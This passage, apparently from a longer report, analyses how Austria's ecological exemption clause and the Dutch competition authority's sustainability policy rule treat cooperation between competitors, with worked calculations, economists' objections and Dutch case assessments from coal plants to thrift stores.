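The companies must next show that they could not achieve the gain with a less restrictive agreement. The authority ignores gains that competition would have produced anyway. Like the Commission, it also ignores improvements that the law already requires, unless the companies show, for example, that they cannot comply separately or that the first to act would be at a disadvantage. The agreement's terms and duration may not go beyond what the ecological benefit requires.

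Companies also cannot use the deeming rule if they could achieve the same gain without the agreement and the agreement only makes it cheaper. They must then prove in the ordinary way that their customers receive a fair share.

The explanatory notes illustrate indispensability with compact packaging, an example taken from the consumer goods company Unilever. According to this example, packaging that creates less waste does not catch on while conventional packaging remains on sale. Unilever had an obvious interest in this conclusion. An authority might also ask whether companies had first tried telling customers that the smaller box holds the same amount. The washing-machine producers, by comparison, had first tried advertising.

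### Which benefits qualify

The third step is to show that the gain is ecological. The authority accepts contributions to climate protection, adaptation to climate change, recycling and longer-lasting products, pollution control, biodiversity, and the protection of water and seas. It takes much of this list from the EU's Taxonomy Regulation, which defines environmentally sustainable investments. The benefit can arise outside the market where the agreement restricts competition, or outside Austria. Helping the environment need not have been the companies' main aim.

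The clause does not cover purely social benefits. Competitors that agree to buy only from suppliers with better working conditions, for example, have to meet the ordinary fair share condition. The clause is therefore much narrower than the Commission's concept of sustainability, and as it stands it would not cover an AI safety agreement.

Companies cannot offset serious ecological damage in one area with a gain in another. This rule follows the EU principle of "do no significant harm". An agreement that cut greenhouse gas emissions but badly damaged a river would not qualify for the exemption, even if the climate benefit was worth far more than the river. Under the explanatory notes, an agreement must significantly improve either ecological sustainability or climate neutrality without significantly worsening the other.

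Companies may also have to discount their emission savings. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and many factories need an allowance for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and the EU caps the number of allowances. If some of these companies agree to emit less, they free up allowances that others can use, so total emissions stay the same. The authority calls this the waterbed effect. Cement producers, for example, might cut their own emissions sharply and still contribute little to climate protection. Companies outside the system do not face this problem.

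### What "substantial" means

The authority reads "substantially" to mean that the ecological benefits to society as a whole at least offset the harm to competition in the affected market. A mild restriction therefore needs a smaller benefit than a severe one, and a project does not have to be large to qualify.

The Commission's test was U + N + sC ≥ H, in which only the buyers' fraction s of the collective benefit C counts. The Austrian test is simpler:

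C ≥ H

Here C includes all ecological benefits, whoever receives them, but no other benefits. The agreement in the earlier example, which cost its buyers €50 million and produced cleaner air worth €400 million, fails the Commission's test but easily passes the Austrian one. If the cleaner air were worth only €40 million, the agreement would fail in Austria too, because the clause changes whose benefits count but not how large they must be relative to the harm.

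Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. The people who gain could fully compensate the buyers and still be better off, but they need not pay anything.

The explanatory notes seem to set a stricter standard than the authority does. They require benefits that clearly outweigh the disadvantages, whereas the authority accepts benefits that equal them. An agreement with ecological benefits of €55 million and harm of €50 million would meet the authority's standard, but a court that followed the notes might reject it. The authority also warns that agreements with unclear or slight ecological benefits will not usually qualify, so an agreement with a tiny benefit might fail even if its harm was smaller.

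### When companies need figures

The authority accepts a comparison in words if it is clear from the start whether the ecological benefit or the harm from the restriction is larger, for instance because the restriction is minor and the benefit obvious. If only one of the two is uncertain, the companies may need to estimate only that one. If it is unclear which is larger, they have to estimate both, and may have to convert benefits such as cleaner water into money.

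Suppose an agreement costs customers €5 million a year and avoids 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the trading system does not cover. It passes if each tonne avoided is worth at least €50. A rough calculation should be enough if every credible estimate is well above €50, but if the estimates range from €30 to €200, the companies will have to defend the one they choose. The authority does not set a value. It refers companies to research on the damage that carbon dioxide causes and on the cost of avoiding emissions, and tells them to take account of existing and foreseeable carbon taxes.

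For other benefits, companies can use independent studies if the circumstances are comparable, or commission their own, including surveys of a representative sample. They must disclose their methods and assumptions and give upper and lower limits for their estimates. They cannot rely on their own opinion of what the public wants.

### Residual competition

The last condition is that enough competition remains. The authority follows the more lenient approach of the Commission's 2023 guidelines, which were then still a draft, so agreements that cover a whole industry can meet this condition. For example, competitors may agree to give up a polluting technology if they still compete on the price or quality of the finished product.

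### Arguments for and against the clause

Robertson praised the clause for its clarity and illustrated it with a factory whose sustainability initiative reduces pollution and improves the health of people living nearby, while buyers on the other side of the country pay slightly more. The neighbours had been bearing the harm caused by making the product, so on this view the higher price takes away a saving that buyers had enjoyed at the neighbours' expense. The argument is strong where the agreement reduces damage that the product itself causes, but weaker for benefits that have little to do with the product, because buyers are then paying for something that others receive.

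The Austrian bar association (ÖRAK) welcomed the aim of the clause but doubted that anyone could apply it. It gave the example of two airlines, the only ones on a route, agreeing to raise fares fivefold to pay for sustainable biofuel. It thought that weighing passengers' interests against those of other people and future generations would be difficult, if not impossible. This agreement would fail anyway because it fixes prices, but the same difficulty arises if the airlines agree only to use biofuel and set their own fares separately. The authority's solution is to express the gains and losses in money where necessary. That makes the comparison possible, but it counts a euro lost by a passenger the same as a euro gained by anyone else, which is a choice about fairness as well as economics.

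The clause also does little to stop the companies from profiting. Suppose cleaner production costs an industry €10 million, but weaker competition lets it charge buyers €50 million more, and the environment gains €60 million. The benefit exceeds the harm to buyers, so the contribution is substantial. Customers then depend for protection on the indispensability condition, under which the authority can ask whether the companies could have made production cleaner with an agreement that left more price competition. The Commission's objection that the companies might take the gain while buyers bear the harm is therefore serious in Austria.

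The objection about democratic mandate has less force in Austria because parliament, not the competition authority, decided that ecological benefits to outsiders count. The authority still has to judge what those benefits are worth, since parliament set no values for carbon dioxide, clean water or biodiversity.

The authority was sceptical of the clause when it commented on the draft on 17 May 2021 (Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, 2021). It argued that free competition drives innovation, and that studies had regularly found little investment in sustainability under agreements of this kind. It also feared that companies would use such agreements to avoid stricter environmental rules, and preferred to prioritise prosecuting agreements that harm the environment.

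### Advice from the authority

The clause is part of the Cartel Act, so it binds the Austrian courts. An agreement that meets the clause's conditions is lawful under Austrian competition law, whoever challenges it. The guidelines offer less protection, because they bind neither the courts nor the Federal Cartel Prosecutor, the second public body that takes part in cartel proceedings.

Companies that remain in doubt after assessing their own agreement can ask the authority for an informal assessment, preferably well before the agreement starts. The authority relies on the documents they submit and normally consults the prosecutor. Its opinion applies only to the facts described, and courts and other authorities can disagree with it. Companies can also ask about an agreement already in effect, but they must suspend it during the review or agree on other suitable measures with the authority.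 If companies continue despite a negative opinion, the authority can open an investigation and ask the Cartel Court to stop the agreement and impose a fine.

### Early experience with the clause

The government had expected the Austrian Federal Competition Authority to gain some practical experience with the clause before writing guidelines. In November 2021, two months after the clause took effect, Austria reported in a note published as the OECD's *Environmental Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2021) that there was no such experience yet. The authority published draft guidelines in June 2022 and asked for examples of agreements that would need the exemption. It received more than 20 responses, including from experts, ministries, courts and professional associations. The only manufacturer it thanks by name is Henkel, which makes detergents and adhesives.

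The consultation showed how hard it was to find suitable examples, and the authority published the final guidelines without any, promising to add some as cases arose. The guidelines describe several kinds of cooperation, such as awareness campaigns, open standards and lists of sustainable suppliers, but these normally do not restrict competition and so need no exemption. When the authority announced the final version, it wrote that it "remains to be seen" which agreements the guidelines would be relevant for.

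The lack of examples is not surprising, because many agreements have no use for the clause. In the authority's experience, competition law had already allowed sustainability cooperation. Agreements that restrict competition but benefit their buyers enough can use the ordinary exemption. Competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less have a separate exemption for minor cartels, unless they aim to fix prices, limit production or sales, or share markets. Many larger agreements affect trade between member states. ÖRAK predicted that the clause would mostly be available to very small companies, which could not be expected to understand the finer points of competition law.

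## The Netherlands: a published rule on what will not be investigated

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) can't change Dutch or European law, whereas the Austrian parliament could rewrite the fair share condition for agreements under Austrian law. ACM first tried to persuade the European Commission to interpret the condition more generously. When that only partly worked, ACM published a rule setting out which sustainability agreements it would not investigate.

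### The drafts of 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 ACM consulted on a first set of draft guidelines, *Sustainability agreements* (2020). It singled out what it called environmental-damage agreements, which reduce pollution, greenhouse gas emissions or the use of polluting materials. Environmental damage is a negative externality, a cost that falls on society and is not included in the product's price. ACM proposed to count the benefits of these agreements to Dutch society as a whole. Those benefits had to equal or exceed the losses of the product's users, according to ACM's summary of the proposal, *Draft guidelines ‘Sustainability Agreements’*. The Austrian authority adopted the same comparison, C ≥ H, two years later. The agreement also had to help, efficiently, to meet an environmental standard that binds the Dutch government.

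ACM gave two reasons for asking buyers to accept less than full compensation. Their demand for the product creates the problem, and they enjoy the cleaner environment as much as everybody else.

One of its worked examples concerns five producers of a semi-finished product who agree to become carbon-neutral within five years. The EU's emissions trading system does not cover them, so their cuts do not free up allowances for other companies to use (the "waterbed effect"). Prices rise by an estimated 7%. Over ten years the avoided emissions are worth more than the price increase, but the buyers make up only 30% of the Dutch population, and 30% of the benefit does not cover their loss. The agreement therefore passes only if the benefit to the rest of the population also counts, and not if buyers must be no worse off. ACM valued the emissions at "prevention cost", a price based on what it takes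 to reach the government's climate target. An agreement that costs buyers less than this is an efficient way of reaching the target. This gave companies an official starting point for their calculations, which the Austrian authority does not offer.

For all other sustainability agreements, including those on wages, public health and animal welfare, ACM still required full compensation. In another example, five slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree to sell only meat from pigs kept in better conditions. Pork becomes 10% more expensive at first and almost 5% more expensive after ten years, but consumers are willing to pay only 3% more, so the agreement does not meet the requirement. ACM reasoned that animal welfare involves no negative externality, which is debatable, since people who don't eat pork may also mind how pigs live.

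ACM received 27 responses to the first draft, most of them positive, according to its *Memo concerning the results of the public consultation of the second draft*. It published a revised version of *Sustainability agreements* in January 2021. Under the revision, an agreement could also qualify if it served a concrete policy goal, such as a national target for cutting carbon dioxide by a given year, even if no binding standard existed. Such an agreement could not cost users more than any forthcoming government measure with a similar aim. If an agreement had both environmental and social aims, ACM would count environmental benefits for society as a whole but social benefits only for buyers.

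Companies whose plans still failed could turn to the government, because competition law does not apply to general rules that the legislature adopts in the public interest. A 2019 bill proposed letting a minister make an industry's sustainability initiative binding on the whole sector, but in January 2021 ACM did not know whether the bill would pass.

### The campaign in Brussels

ACM's *Guidelines on sustainability agreements are ready for further European coordination* called the second draft an "opening move" towards a common European approach. ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, made the case for it to competition lawyers that April. His *Sustainability and Cooperation* (Snoep, 2021) argued that requiring full compensation was a policy the Commission had chosen in 2004, without any change in legislation or case law. In 1994, the Commission had exempted a joint plant of Philips and Osram partly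 because cleaner production would reduce air pollution, and it had not calculated how much of that benefit went to the buyers. In its 2000 washing-machine decision, it found that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

Snoep illustrated the problem with two companies that sell 100 units to 100 of the 400 people in a society. Each unit causes €1 of pollution damage, and clean production costs €0.40 more per unit. Neither company switches alone, because it would lose its customers to the other. If both switch, buyers pay €40 more and society gains €100. The buyers are a quarter of society, so their share of the gain is €25. The agreement fails the Commission's test because that share is less than the extra €40 they pay.

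### What ACM gave up in 2023

On 4 October 2023, after the Commission kept the full compensation requirement in its 2023 guidelines, ACM replaced its drafts with a policy rule less than half as long. In *Sustainability and Competition* (2023), the Bird & Bird lawyers Kuipers, Beetstra and van Roosmalen interpret this change as a retreat from ACM's earlier ambitions.

ACM's *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals* explains that the authority now follows the Commission because many sustainability agreements can affect trade between member states. It also explains that, under Dutch administrative law, an authority uses a guidance document to say how it interprets the law and a policy rule to say how it will use its powers.

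ACM gave up its interpretation but kept much of the result. In its drafts, ACM concluded that the carbon-neutral producers met the fair share condition, which would make their agreement lawful if it also met the other conditions. ACM no longer says so. *Going Dutch on sustainability*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that ACM applies the Commission's guidelines if it does take up a case. The producers could well lose such a case. In the policy rule, ACM promises only that it will in principle not pursue them, and other authorities and courts need not follow the rule.

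The retreat had little effect on companies at the time, because none had yet brought ACM an agreement that needed the more generous test. In March 2022 ACM had found that the Commission's draft already permitted every plan businesses had submitted to ACM, according to its *European Commission's proposal offers businesses more leeway to make sustainability agreements*.

### Agreements to comply with existing rules

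ACM departs from the Commission in two situations. In one, companies agree solely to comply with a precise and binding sustainability rule that the authorities have not fully implemented or do not fully enforce. The Commission places such agreements outside Article 101 when the rule comes from an international treaty. ACM treats agreements to comply with national and European rules similarly, but promises only not to act against them.

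ACM had asked the Commission for a wider exception in 2022. It argued that competition law has no reason to preserve rivalry among companies that are breaking other laws, whether directly or indirectly. If one company saves money by ignoring a recycling duty, its rivals face pressure to do the same, and an agreement to comply removes an advantage that no company should have had. ACM therefore does not assess whether such agreements leave buyers better off. It applied this part of the policy rule to an agreement among waste collectors on the day it published the rule.

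The word "solely" limits what companies can add to an agreement. In an example from both drafts, wood processors with 90% of the Dutch market agree to respect the logging and labour laws of the countries they buy from. They may keep a common list of approved regions and pay into a fund that checks compliance. But they may not agree on a fixed surcharge to recover their costs, since each can decide that for itself. They also should not publish the names of their suppliers, because doing so could reveal sensitive information to rivals.

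### Environmental-damage agreements

The other situation preserves the core of the drafts. After an initial look at an environmental-damage agreement, ACM does not continue its investigation if the following conditions are met:

- The agreement helps, efficiently, to achieve a specific national or international objective for preventing environmental damage, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions.
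- It is plausible that the companies need the agreement to achieve the environmental benefits.
- It is plausible that these benefits sufficiently outweigh the possible harm to competition.
- The buyers belong to the group that benefits, and receive an "appreciable and objective" part of the benefits.
- Sufficient competition remains.

"Plausible" is a lower standard than the proof companies must provide when they claim an exemption. But benefits that "sufficiently outweigh" the harm must presumably exceed it by some margin, whereas in the first draft they only had to equal it.

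The phrase about the buyers' part comes from ACM's reading of two EU court cases, *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), on the pricing of medicines, and *MasterCard* (2014), on card payment fees. ACM's *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*, a summary of a legal memo, concludes that these cases require only "appreciable objective advantages" for the buyers who lose, not full compensation, and that benefits to other people can count towards a fair share.

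In Snoep's example, buyers lose €40 and get back €25 of the €100 total benefit. The agreement fails the Commission's test, but €25 is surely an appreciable part of €100. If the buyers were one person in a hundred instead of one in four, they would get back €1, and it would be much less clear whether that was an appreciable part. ACM's wording doesn't specify how small a part is enough, as the Commission had warned.

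The condition also makes the Dutch rule narrower than the Austrian clause, which deems buyers to benefit and does not require that they actually do. An agreement to use sustainable cotton would face the same problem under the Dutch rule as under the Commission's guidelines, because the buyers live far from the fields. The Austrian authority could count the whole environmental benefit. The difference matters less for greenhouse gases, because everyone gains from a more stable climate.

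ACM, like the Commission, counts social goals as sustainability, but they do not qualify an agreement for this second exception. Companies that agree to pay a living wage must either show that they are only complying with a binding rule or satisfy the Commission's ordinary test, which requires that buyers be fully compensated.

### Asking ACM for guidance

As in Austria, companies assess their own agreement first and can then ask for informal guidance. ACM described this procedure in its second draft, and it has changed little since.

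1. The companies contact ACM, preferably while they can still change the plan.
2. They submit a description of the agreement and their own assessment of it. For an environmental-damage agreement, that means saying which emissions will fall, by how much, over what period and how likely this is. They also need to explain why a less restrictive agreement would not work and what competition will remain.
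3. ACM assesses the plan from this file and from public information. It does not open an investigation of its own. If it sees a risk, it says so and helps to look for a solution, such as dropping a clause that the companies can do without.
4. ACM gives its informal opinion, usually after several months.
5. It publishes the opinion, leaving out confidential business information, so that other companies can use it.

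ACM's opinion is only as reliable as the information the companies supplied, which ACM has not tested. A rival or customer who disagrees may have facts that the companies left out. Publishing the opinion gives such people a chance to object and, over time, builds a collection of worked cases. The list on ACM's page for the policy rule shows that ACM was still adding cases in July 2026.

### Protection from fines

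Companies may try in good faith to follow the policy rule and still misapply it. Since its first draft, ACM has promised not to fine them if they discussed the agreement with ACM well in advance and ACM saw no major concerns at the time. If the agreement later turns out to break the law, they must change it promptly when ACM asks.

The promise extends to companies that never approached ACM, if they published their agreement and followed ACM's rules in good faith. They too have to adjust the agreement on request. A small trade association can therefore get some protection without months of correspondence. The publication requirement excludes secret cartels, because it exposes an agreement to customers, competitors and journalists from the start.

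The promise covers only ACM's fines. Companies may still have to abandon an investment they made under the agreement, and they lose the protection if they ignore a request to change the agreement.

### The economists' objection

ACM assumes that companies will sometimes do more for sustainability by cooperating than by competing, but Maarten Pieter Schinkel, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, has argued for years that they are likely to do less when they cooperate.

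The argument rests on a model in Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*. Two companies sell similar products. Each first decides how sustainable to make its product, and then how much of it to produce. Buyers are willing to pay for sustainability, so the price company 1 can charge is

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Here a is the basic strength of demand, v₁ is the sustainability of company 1's product, and q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the two companies sell. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar buyers consider the products. Each unit costs k to produce, and reaching sustainability level v costs rv²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

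Competing companies invest in sustainability partly to take customers from each other. When two companies set their sustainability levels jointly, they lose this reason to invest, because one company's gain is partly the other's loss. From the same starting level of sustainability, joint decisions reduce the return on a small further improvement by the fraction γ/2, which is a quarter when γ is 0.5.

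The model gives the following results for γ = 0.5, r = 2 and a − k = 100.

| What the companies decide jointly | Sustainability of each product | Quantity each sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 |
| Quantities only | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The sustainability levels come out in this order whatever numbers are used. Buyers in the model are better off the more they buy, so here they do best under full competition. An agreement on sustainability alone, the kind authorities are most willing to allow, produces the least sustainability. If the companies fix quantities instead, they can compete only on sustainability, so they invest more in it. When products are very similar and investment is cheap, even buyers can gain from a cartel that fixes quantities.

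*Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) extends the model to investments that also change production costs. In the extended model, quantity agreements that benefit buyers are unprofitable, so companies would not make them voluntarily. The model is therefore not an argument for cartels.

Requiring full compensation does not make sustainability agreements worthwhile either. To leave buyers no worse off, the companies in the table would have to return to a level of 27.1, which competition delivers anyway. Yet Schinkel thinks a weaker requirement would be worse. In slides published by the economists' network CEPR (2022), he argues that counting benefits to outsiders moves wealth from buyers to other people, perhaps from poor to rich. It also reduces the sustainability that companies must deliver for a given price increase,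 which Schinkel (2023) describes as a thinner "green coating". In Snoep's figures, buyers lose €40 and make up a quarter of society, so full compensation requires an environmental benefit of €160. If everyone's benefit counts, €40 is enough.

The European consumer organisation BEUC shares part of this concern, and insisted in *Sustainability and competition* that consumers should not end up paying for businesses' sustainability agreements.

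### The replies

In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust* (2021), the competition lawyer Maurits Dolmans argues that the complaint about taxing buyers is backwards, because producers and buyers already impose costs on everyone else. He adds that a supplier has little reason to produce cleanly if rivals then take its market share. This challenges the model's main assumption, that buyers pay for sustainability. In Snoep's example, buyers pay nothing for it. Competition then gives the companies no reason to clean up, so an agreement can't make matters worse for the environment.

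But if buyers pay nothing, it is unclear why companies seeking profit would sign the agreement. They might want to improve the reputation of the whole industry or avoid a campaign against it. Schinkel and Spiegel allow for such motives through "spillovers", the extent to which one company's investment also raises demand for its rival's product. If s is the size of this effect relative to the effect on the company's own demand, an agreement on sustainability produces more of it than competition does whenever

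s > γ/2

In the example above, that means a spillover of more than a quarter. Without an agreement, each company holds back because the other would share the benefit without contributing. Dolmans proposed that the British competition authority apply a similar criterion, asking whether companies gain in the long run when their rivals become more sustainable, whether that gain matches the public's, and whether the companies are really pursuing it.

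The dispute is partly about facts that differ between markets. A green label that wins customers from a rival is a bad subject for an agreement, while protecting a fishing ground that every company depends on may be a good one. *Green antitrust* (Schinkel and Treuren, 2021) argues that the economic evidence so far favours more competition. Supporters of ACM's approach do not deny that competition can help. *Competition Policy* (Holmes, 2024) describes competition's effect on the green transition as both positive and negative.

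An authority could also try to tell good agreements from bad ones. An agreement that yields less sustainability than competition offers no benefit, and would fail ACM's condition that the companies need it. Schinkel and Spiegel did not model an authority's decisions in detail, but they doubt that it can reliably work out what competition would have achieved. Schinkel would have the authority ask whether the first company to act is in fact at a disadvantage, whether an agreement would move the industry out of that position, and whether the industry would need the agreement permanently to stay out of it or only for a time. These questions also suit ACM's necessity condition, although Schinkel would apply them more strictly than ACM, which accepts a plausible answer.

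Snoep answered other critics in his 2021 speech. He told those who feared exemptions for every social goal that the proposal covered only environmental damage, and only where government had set a target. Others thought authorities would misjudge the benefits, and he replied that official prices already exist for greenhouse gases. He accepted that agreements between companies might in theory slow regulation, but thought the climate targets for 2030 and 2050 left no time to wait for ideal solutions.

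By the autumn of 2023, Snoep had lower expectations of the new rules. According to Kuipers and colleagues, he told a conference that he did not expect ground-breaking cases, because sustainability agreements are a great idea in theory but harder to put into practice. He added that many green initiatives end early, but that companies could at least no longer blame competition law for this.

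## Dutch assessments of actual agreements, from coal plants to shipbuilding

ACM published opinions on planned agreements for ten years before it wrote the policy rule. It rejected two early plans that would have made electricity and chicken more expensive. Since 2022 it has accepted a series of others, most of which hardly restrict competition.

### The plan to close five coal plants

In September 2013 Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed a national Energy Agreement. It included a plan for electricity producers to close five coal-fired power plants from the 1980s, three at the start of 2016 and two in July 2017. The producers' trade association asked ACM whether competition law allowed the plan. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* concluded that it probably did not.

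The five plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. Without them, plants with higher costs would run more often, which would raise the price of electricity. The industry argued that the companies had only 7% of a wider north-west European market, and that the Netherlands had more capacity than it needed. ACM still considered the market national, and calculated that prices would rise despite the spare capacity.

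ACM commissioned ECN, a Dutch energy research centre, to model the effects. ECN looked at the years 2016 to 2021, because it expected all five plants to close by 2022 anyway for commercial reasons. The averages per year were:

| Effect of the plan | Amount per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less nitrogen oxide | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Less sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
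| Fewer fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Less carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | none | none |
| **Total benefit** | | | **about €30 million** |
| **Higher electricity costs** | wholesale price up 0.9% | | **€75 million** |

Over the six years, Dutch electricity users would have paid €450 million more and received benefits worth €180 million.

The Netherlands had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so ACM valued reductions in these pollutants at their prevention cost, which was the cost of using other measures to stay below the ceilings. Fine particles had no ceiling, so ACM valued the harm they do to health and life expectancy.

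The assessment gave no value to the plants' carbon dioxide reductions because of the waterbed effect in the EU's emissions trading system, in which other companies would use the plants' spare allowances. Those companies would spend less on cutting their own emissions, but the savings would be spread over the whole trading area and hardly any would reach Dutch electricity users. Leaving out carbon dioxide decided the outcome, since the costs exceeded the benefits by €45 million a year and valuing the carbon savings at just under €10 a tonne would have closed the gap.

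The plan would probably have failed ACM's later, more generous test too. Most of the people who would have breathed the cleaner air also bought Dutch electricity, so ACM had already counted their benefits, and the trading system would still have cancelled out the carbon savings.

The industry also pointed to benefits elsewhere in the Energy Agreement. The producers would invest in offshore wind only if the coal closures went ahead, and the industry's consultants calculated that higher electricity prices would save the government €18 million a year in renewable energy subsidies. ACM found no direct causal link between the closures and these benefits, and even €18 million would have covered less than half of the gap. The estimates were uncertain in both directions, but the companies had to prove that they met the conditions for exemption, so ACM did not resolve the doubt in their favour. It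 did not examine whether the closures were indispensable, and suggested that the companies look for a less restrictive solution.

Critics complained that ACM should have assessed the Energy Agreement as a whole. ACM board member Henk Don replied in a newspaper article, published in English as *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He wrote that ACM had not judged whether closing the plants was good for society. He argued that the conditions for exemption exist to stop producers from choosing a public interest for themselves and harming their buyers in its name, and that the government could legislate if it wanted to offset buyers' losses with other people's gains. According to a letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the organisations behind the Energy Agreement accepted ACM's conditions and looked for alternatives.

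### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch poultry producers, suppliers and supermarkets planned to replace ordinary supermarket chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", meat from birds kept in better conditions. Shoppers would no longer have been able to buy the cheaper ordinary chicken. ACM found that the arrangements restricted competition and did not qualify for an exemption.

Chicken welfare has no official price, as air pollution does, so ACM relied on a study of what shoppers would pay for it. The researchers used conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between products with different features and prices. Shoppers were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilo, but the measures would have cost €1.46, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability?* (2015). In the terms of the Commission's later test, the non-use benefit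 N covered little more than half of the harm H.

The result did not rule out other agreements of this kind, since the study confirmed that shoppers will pay something for sustainability. If shoppers had valued the improvements at more than €1.46, the companies would have had a good case. A post on Kluwer Competition Law Blog questioned ACM's reasoning on indispensability, particularly on whether a supermarket gains or loses by acting first.

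ACM later studied what happened after it turned down the plan. Its *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'* reported that companies had launched their own initiatives and that the faster-growing breeds had almost disappeared from supermarkets. According to *ACM*, an article in the trade magazine Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, welfare standards had risen above those of the rejected plan, and chicken with an independent quality mark had almost doubled its market share between 2014 and 2018.

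This is good evidence for Schinkel's view that competition can produce more sustainability than an agreement, although supermarkets might also have exceeded the minimum if they had agreed on one. It casts some doubt on the study too, because if shoppers valued the improvements at little more than half their cost, it is surprising that supermarkets largely stopped selling the cheaper chicken. The improvements may have become cheaper, or shoppers may have come to value them more once better chicken was normal, which a study done beforehand could not measure.

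### Shell, TotalEnergies and carbon storage

In June 2022 ACM accepted an agreement between two competitors, Shell and TotalEnergies, to set a price. They planned to store carbon dioxide from Dutch industry in empty gas fields under the North Sea as part of Aramis, a project with two state-owned companies. According to ACM's *Shell and TotalEnergies can collaborate in the storage of CO2*, they wanted to sell about the first 20% of the pipeline's capacity together and compete for the rest. They would sell the joint part, 5 million tonnes a year, at a common tariff for 15 years.

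ACM could not rule out an appreciable restriction of competition, because the companies would jointly set prices, capacity and quality. Their joint sales would cover about 20.4% of the new market, just above the 20% limit of an EU exemption for specialisation agreements. The plan therefore had to meet the usual four conditions. White & Case's *Recent guidance on sustainability cooperation from the Dutch Competition Authority* describes how ACM applied them.

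The project would create a new service and save the companies from building the same infrastructure twice. Customers would receive a fair share of the benefits because they gained an option, and a factory that found storage too expensive could still buy emission allowances. The agreement was indispensable because customers needed to know that storage would not be interrupted, and neither company could guarantee this alone. Enough competition would remain because Shell, TotalEnergies and other operators would compete for the other 80% of the capacity.

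That was enough for an exemption, but ACM also applied its draft guidelines. Using a rough estimate, it judged that even if the customers had been worse off, the benefits to them and to society would probably have outweighed their losses. Hirst (2022), in *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability*, notes that this extra step may look superfluous but gives companies important guidance. The step is also hard to reconcile with the coal case, because the customers for carbon storage were part of the emissions trading system too, and ACM's announcement does not explain why the carbon savings counted this time.

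More than 20 potential customers came forward for the Aramis carbon storage project, and they wanted more capacity than it offered, according to the project's own website (Aramis, 2023). TankTerminals' *Netherlands Backs Carbon Storage Project as Total, Shell Step Back* reports that Shell and TotalEnergies nevertheless reduced their role later. The Dutch government stepped in to support the project, and a final investment decision was then expected in 2026.

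### Garden centres and illegal pesticides

In September 2022 ACM accepted a collective boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to buy from certain suppliers. Competition authorities usually oppose such agreements. Members of the Dutch garden retail association had agreed to have plants tested at random in accredited laboratories and to refuse those with residues of illegal pesticides. Growers whose plants failed could supply the members again once they had explained what they had changed and passed another test.

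In its *Letter in response to sustainability initiative about reduction of illegal pesticides*, ACM applied its principle that competition law does not protect an advantage gained by breaking other laws. It therefore did not consider the agreement anticompetitive, and did not have to measure benefits or apply the exemption. But it required the arrangements to be open and transparent. ACM's chairman, Snoep, added that the retailers had to follow a fair procedure before they excluded anyone.

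ACM reviewed the initiative's results two years later in its *Impact assessment of sustainability initiative in garden retail sector* (2025). The participants accounted for about 70% of retail sales of ornamental plants and flowers. They had confronted growers over suspected illegal pesticides six times. A grower faced a collective ban only after a repeated discovery, and this had not happened yet.

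The effect on pesticide use was unclear. The participants' own tests showed fewer illegal residues, but the improvement appears to have begun just before the sanctions formally took effect. The Dutch food safety regulator saw no improvement in its inspections, which use different methods. ACM still concluded that the agreement was good for competition, mainly because the retailers were using it. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. ACM interviewed the trade association, an environmental group involved in the scheme and the regulator, but no growers, and it did not analyse prices statistically.

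### Natural stone and metals

In February 2025 ACM assessed TruStone, an agreement among stone companies in the Netherlands and Flanders, trade unions, civil society groups and public purchasers. ACM's *Informal guidance TruStone Initiative* (2025) notes that the parties drew it up under the guidance of the Social and Economic Council, a Dutch advisory body. The companies promised to look for harm to people, animals and the environment in their supply chains and to deal with it.

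Each company in the TruStone initiative mainly takes on duties in its own supply chain. ACM therefore saw no risk of an appreciable restriction of competition, according to the Dutch original of its opinion, *Informele beoordeling Initiatief TruStone*. It also expected no disadvantages for customers, such as higher prices, as reported in ACM's *Collaboration in natural stone sector helps companies make production chain more sustainable*. It did not have to weigh environmental benefits against harm to buyers.

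The metals agreement of November 2025 is similar. Companies investigate the risks in their own supply chains, report on them publicly, plan how to reduce them and attend joint training, for example on workers' right to join a union. ACM allowed the progress expected of each company to depend on factors such as its size. Ersbøll's *Dutch Competition Authority Issues Positive Guidance On Sustainability Collaboration* describes the precautions the participants took against sharing sensitive information. According to ACM's *Informal guidance sectoral agreement metals sector*, the opinion concerned the second four-year term of a collaboration that had existed since 2019, about six years before ACM published the opinion.

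In March 2025 ACM also gave an opinion on an agreement of this kind in the clothing industry, in its *Informal guidance Alliance on Sustainable Garments, Textile, and Shoes* (2025).

### The 2026 opinions

Dutch thrift stores collect and sort used textiles, often under contracts with much larger organisations. Their trade association, BKN, has 65 members with about 250 stores, and wanted to negotiate standard terms for all of them on liability, reporting, notice periods and how to show that a store has met its targets. ACM's *Informal guidance for BKN* (June 2026) found that thrift stores do not compete on such terms. BKN would not discuss any store's quantities, and each store could still agree on different terms. ACM saw no appreciable restriction of competition and did not estimate the environmental benefit.

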